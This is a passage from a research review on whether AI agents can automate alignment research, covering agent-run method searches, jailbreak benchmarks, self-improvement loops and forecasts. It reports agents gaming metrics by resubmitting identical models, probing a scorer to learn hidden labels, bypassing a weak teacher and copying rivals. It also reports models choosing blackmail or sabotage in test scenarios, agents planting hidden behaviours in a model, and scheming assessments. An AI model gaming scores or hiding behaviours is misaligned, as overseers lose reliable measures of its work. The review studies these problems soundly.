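They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark:

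| Benchmark in the search | Median gap closed by each agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Each team's winning method was then tested on three measures that had not guided its search. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching on several benchmarks at once therefore seems very important. Wen and colleagues had recommended this in April, after their own agents searched on a single chat task.

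This doesn't fully explain the difference between the April and August results, because the studies differed in many other ways. The August agents ran on a newer model and had to submit trained models, while the April agents submitted predictions. Methods for the August problems may also transfer more easily. A small model that gives in to every objection has a lot of room to improve, and training it to stand firm doesn't depend on a weak signal that may be absent in another model.

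Another plausible reason is that many August methods adapt to the model they train. About three quarters of them used the model's own answers as training data, much as self-improvement loops do. Nearly all the sycophancy methods, for example, trained the model on answers it had given without pressure from a user. When researchers move such a method to a larger model, the larger model writes its own examples. But the April label-correction method also recalculated its inputs for each model, and it still failed on Sonnet 4. No experiment has varied any of these factors separately.

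The August test was also easier, because the methods moved from small open models to somewhat larger ones. Chen and colleagues did not try their small-model methods on a production model. The nearest equivalent in April would have been a test on a Qwen model with 8 or 14 billion parameters, which Wen and colleagues did not run.

### Searching on the large model itself

Chen and colleagues ran a new search on a production-scale model. Agents powered by Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using an early checkpoint that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours they tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

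Agents that can search on the large model don't need a method from a small one, so transfer matters less. But the result also lacks an independent test, because the agents were trying to improve scores on the same Petri audit that measured it. In the small-model experiments, Petri had been held out of the search. The single-benchmark runs showed that a large gain on the measure used in the search can come with almost no gain elsewhere. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning, which a production model would normally undergo.

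In two week-long searches on open models, twelve agents worked on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using a Petri audit that covered ten problems together. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen, and both models improved on all ten problems.

Models that refused more harmless requests could score much higher. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected any model that became more likely to refuse such requests. On the 32B model, the best permitted method scored 21.6 overall, while the best rejected one scored 48.0. Every method that scored between them failed the same check. Without that check, the search would have reported more than twice the gain for a less useful model.

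### Lucky scores and fresh implementations

Anthropic released the code for both studies, but no outside group seems to have published a rerun of either. A natural first step would be to repeat the April search with new test questions or to apply the August methods to models the researchers did not use.

*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an outside audit of a different kind of task, examined whether a good score belongs to an agent's idea or to the particular program that carried it out. The researchers fixed the description of each idea, had agents write several independent programs for it, and compared the winning program with fresh ones. Their 31 tasks involved classifying rows of data in tables, but the audit suggests checking the same thing for alignment methods.

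None of the four main tests found a significant effect. In a secondary comparison, the winning programs beat new implementations of the same ideas by about 0.4 points of accuracy, but in one version of the analysis, nearly all of that advantage depended on a single task. Luck in the implementation therefore seems to matter little on these tasks, though it could matter more in alignment training, where programs are longer and scores are noisier.

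Agents can also exploit noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact saw the same habit in two of three case studies from August 2026. In each study, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and submitted results to a shared leaderboard. Researchers paused individual agents to ask what they were trying to do.

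In one case, the agents had to teach a model made-up groups of associated concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape. Scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but the check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a rival's, and another had submitted more than ten near-identical versions after deciding that the score was mostly noise.

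Another group of agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude was shaping the opinions of AI safety researchers. A language model scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had found that resubmitting the same text could earn a higher score by luck. Asking them to do better research had little effect. A second run, with a different Claude model and without those requests, had a similar result.

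In the most useful run, agents tried to plant in a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. The metric was broken, and their first attempts already got top scores. Since they could not improve their place on the leaderboard, they devised harder tests and found a method that passed them. A repeat run produced similar tests and strategies, which suggests that the agents' behaviour is reproducible, but Arcadia Impact did not test whether the methods worked on other models. Three cases are also too few to show that removing a metric generally helps.

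### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Alignment training designed by people can also produce gains that are limited to situations similar to the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it chose the harmful option in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal.

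| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data never showed an AI facing such a choice itself, but it worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios, which had about 28 times as much text. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like those in the test could nearly eliminate the harmful choices there, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. They consider such training risky because it keeps the test from detecting a problem that is still there.

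Training on situations unlike the test was not enough by itself. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model still chose the harmful option 19% of the time, barely less than with no added training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of situations. This was also a form of self-improvement, since the model learned from answers it had revised, but people had written the standard it followed.

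Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That training was also meant to make the model less harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit would survive training aimed only at coding or maths.

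Kutasov and colleagues applied these techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements. Those models also changed in many other ways, and the controlled experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. The researchers warn that other developers' models may respond differently and that details they did not document may matter.

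## What the record implies for forecasts of automated alignment

AI agents have already found training methods that make small models behave better, and some people expect them to take over most alignment research soon. One argument for this forecast starts from self-improvement loops and has four premises:

1. Loops raise models' scores now.
2. The gains carry over to stronger models and harder tasks.
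3. The gains compound over many rounds.
4. Researchers can score alignment work well enough to run a loop on it.

If all four premises are true, a model could practise alignment research much as R-Zero's solver practises maths, and improve until people had little to add. The argument needs all four, so it is less likely to hold than any one premise. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give all four together about a 41% chance.

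### Gains now, and on other models

Self-improvement loops raise scores, though often by less than the original papers reported. Self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rates of four of five models by 10 to 16 points, and Absolute Zero improved Qwen and Llama models. But some maths gains shrank when researchers tested the starting model with a better prompt. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, assigning rewards by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

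The evidence on stronger models is mixed. In the five-model test of self-rewarding, the 70B model gained the most and the 3B model almost nothing, so larger models may benefit more than most re-runs suggest. But TTRL produced strong gains on Qwen models and often none on others. Harder tasks are a more serious problem because the training signal tends to fail on them. Majority votes are wrong more often on difficult problems, and models that judge their own answers overrate themselves most on questions they usually get wrong.

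Alignment methods found by agents have a similar record. The method from Anthropic's April study made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4, while the August methods carried over to other small models. Wen and colleagues, who ran the April study, point out that a search on small models can also discard useful methods. Ideas that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones.

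### R-Zero's gains in a straight line

In the ten-round re-run by Li and colleagues, R-Zero raised the maths average of Qwen3-4B-Base from 46.17 to 49.10 in the first three rounds, or 0.98 points a round. A forecast that extended this rate to ten rounds would have predicted a score of 55.9. The model scored 34.6, which was 21 points below the forecast and lower than where it started. The abstract of the original R-Zero paper reports a larger gain of 6.49 points, which would have led to a forecast of 64.2.

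The same exercise is possible for other re-runs with scores for several rounds. The table compares extending a straight line through the early rounds with the simpler forecast that the score stays the same. Scores for R-Zero, R-Quest and likelihood-scored self-rewarding are accuracies, and the rest are length-controlled win rates.

| Loop | Starting model | Rounds known | Round forecast | Straight line | No further change | Measured |
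|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 3 | 10 | 55.9 | 49.1 | 34.6 |
| R-Quest | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5 | 10 | 57.1 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Self-rewarding | Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Self-rewarding | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | 25.3 | 17.0 | 19.9 |
| Self-rewarding | Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 4 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Self-rewarding | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 31.9 | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| Self-rewarding | Mistral-7B | 2 | 4 | 25.2 | 19.0 | 25.5 |
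| Self-rewarding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 | 4 | 35.3 | 30.4 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 | 4 | 39.9 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| Self-rewarding, scored by likelihood | Llama-3-8B | 2 | 5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |

The straight line was the better forecast in three of the ten cases, and in all three the forecast was for only two rounds ahead. It did badly even for R-Quest, which gained very little after the fifth round but did not collapse. J-Zero kept improving through its tenth round, but its judge had already been trained on outside data.

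A few rounds of gains are weak evidence about the tenth round, and a plateau is a safer default forecast than steady growth. R-Quest avoided collapse by checking its questions, so the R-Zero case doesn't show that loops must collapse. One model's result also doesn't show how far performance would fall in a typical loop.

A collapse like this also need not leave a developer with a worse model, because one who tests the model after every round can stop at the third and keep that version. This requires a test with known answers. R-Zero's own training signal would not have clearly revealed the collapse, because the solver's answers can agree just as strongly when the majority is wrong. Much alignment work has no such test, although maths has plenty.

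### Alignment work with a score

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, experiments and proofs can't settle most questions, so people have to rely on thinking about them. Carlsmith considers humanity's record much weaker in conceptual research than in the other two kinds.

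Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, and is therefore fairly optimistic about automating it. Automated researchers could then test ways of evaluating the rest of the research, for example by studying how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks this plan has "a real shot" but could fail if models deliberately sabotage the work or if developers don't give it enough time and money.

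The re-runs suggest that even number-go-up work is harder to evaluate than it looks. For example, whether a model appears to have improved on MATH-500 can depend on the prompt used to test the starting model. But researchers found this problem with ordinary scientific methods, such as control experiments and fresh test questions, which supports Carlsmith's optimism about normal science. The main concern is that a field run by fast AI agents might build a great deal on a faulty result before anyone re-tests it. The ten-round re-run of R-Zero appeared 14 months after the original paper.

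Wen and colleagues make a narrower claim than the four-premise argument, which is that automated research is "already practical" for problems where a score shows whether a method worked. Their agents' results on the chat task support this. They expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

Their own experiments show how hard those evaluations are to design. The agents could not see the correct labels for the test questions, but an agent could change one prediction, submit again, and tell from the score which label was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which were correct, so they no longer needed the weak teacher that the experiment was meant to study.

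None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts in the maths and coding data even worked on the separate questions meant to catch overfitting, so a high score on those questions would not have shown that the agents had found a real method of weak-to-strong supervision.

Wen and colleagues also claim, more ambitiously, that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let AI systems move on to problems where success can't be scored. A method that works on small models but not on Sonnet 4 is still far from general.

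People would still have to choose the metrics. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that some important questions are hard to quantify, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. That question is the second premise applied to alignment. Automating the scored tasks could still help by giving human researchers more time for the questions that are hard to quantify.

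### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Even if agents produce good individual studies, someone has to decide what the studies show together. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are honest.

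The evidence that an agent is safe may be less independent than it looks. Suppose a new agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies of it produce reassuring results, each twice as likely for a safe agent as for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have looked reassuring either way, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would barely lower it.

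Research on self-improvement has had milder versions of this problem. Several papers reported nearly the same scores for R-Zero, but the scores probably came from one set of runs and so weren't independent confirmation. Two software bugs weakened the same baseline in several papers on mixed-policy training. When three judges from different model families had to agree on an answer, they still accepted many of the same wrong ones.

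People caused most of those problems, so shared errors are not unique to AI. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to catch. Agents trained on human approval should make fewer of the mistakes that people notice, which would leave the ones people miss. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they are likely to share blind spots. They could also produce more work than people have time to review.

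These reasons are plausible, but the case rests more on argument than on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test it. One is to give agents the records of a finished research project that is too recent to be in their training data, and compare their conclusions with those the project reached. Another is to have an agent hide errors in a set of papers and see whether reviewers find them.

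Their strongest argument is that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. In most fields, later work corrects earlier mistakes, as re-runs did in self-improvement research, but alignment researchers may have to get some judgments right the first time.

### Choosing between research proposals

To run a loop on open-ended alignment research, a developer would need a reliable way to tell good research from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions, one of which was how to anticipate attacks that existing tests had not covered.

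Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, when they discussed their disagreements and could change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They asked 19 models which proposal in each pair was better.

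The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match them 77% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing, including later ones such as Claude Opus 5. Even Fable 5's result is uncertain, because if 19 people each flipped a coin for all 92 pairs, the luckiest would be right about 60% of the time on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill.

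Part of the problem may be easy to fix. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question. But there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was three more correct choices. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

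The human figure of 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher saw a clear difference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other in only 53% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Nobody carried out the proposed experiments, so the labels record what researchers preferred, not which research would have been more useful.

TASTE therefore counts against the fourth premise, because models can't yet score research proposals reliably and individual researchers barely can either. A developer could pay for discussion and filtering to get better labels, as Baig and colleagues did, but their process yielded only 92 pairs. A model trained on such labels might also learn to imitate researchers' preferences without learning which projects succeed.

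### Forecasts from research benchmarks

Models do much better at designing experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research and development. Each model planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same score.

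Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much compute as the expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Sherburn describes the multiplier as a key input to forecasts of AI progress.

If that trend continued, the multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year, though the uncertainty in the doubling time alone allows anything from about 5-fold to 130-fold. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of measure. When Sherburn looked at the models' final scores from the same experiments, the trend had not sped up, and the doubling time was 14.6 months, or growth of about 1.8-fold a year.

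TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, and results from other benchmarks conflict on how well models do this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse when it gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

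These results may conflict less than they seem to. IdeaTaste rewards a model for proposing what people went on to do, so a better idea that nobody tried would count as a miss, whereas Hall and Myers asked whether the model's idea was better. Neither result is about alignment, but both are reasons not to treat research ability as one skill that can be predicted from a single trend.

Companies' own forecasts concern AI research in general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. According to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra at its launch as the automated research intern that the company had been aiming for. Using these statements to forecast automated alignment assumes that the ability carries over to work that is harder to score.

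Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve models on other tasks. Models already write well, for instance, although no program can check whether writing is good. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably enough to train a model on their feedback, but doubt that the same is true of the hardest judgments in alignment research.

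The re-runs offer some evidence on this dispute, although only from small models. Training on Absolute Zero's Python tasks improved summaries and stories somewhat, while training on maths either made no difference or made them worse. Training on tasks with checkable answers can therefore help with other work, but it doesn't always. Frontier companies train on a far wider range of tasks, which may make transfer more likely.

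### Small open models and frontier systems

The best reason to discount the re-runs is that nearly all of them used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Frontier systems have advanced much faster than those experiments suggested. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, every leading model it tested scored below 1%. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, using OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems.

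OpenAI credits its progress to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it did not get there by running one fixed loop for more rounds. Each loop can level off while progress continues, because people keep replacing it with a better one. The forecast may therefore be true even if the third premise is false. If AI agents could design the replacements too, progress might continue with much less human help, although none of the re-runs tested this.

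But the fastest progress has come on tasks with clear measures of success, and models still do worse at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Better reasoning may not close this gap by itself. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what a user wants, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is an impression rather than a controlled test, but it resembles results from much smaller models trained on a judge's verdicts, which learned to satisfy the judge without becoming more accurate.

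Agents' weakness on tasks that are hard to score affects alignment research more than capabilities research, where a benchmark score often shows whether an idea worked. Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that poor evaluation would slow other kinds of research too, which gives companies strong reasons to improve it. But if capabilities research needs less improvement in evaluation, agents could automate it first. Alignment researchers would then have less time to solve their evaluation problem, and would be working with more powerful systems when they did.
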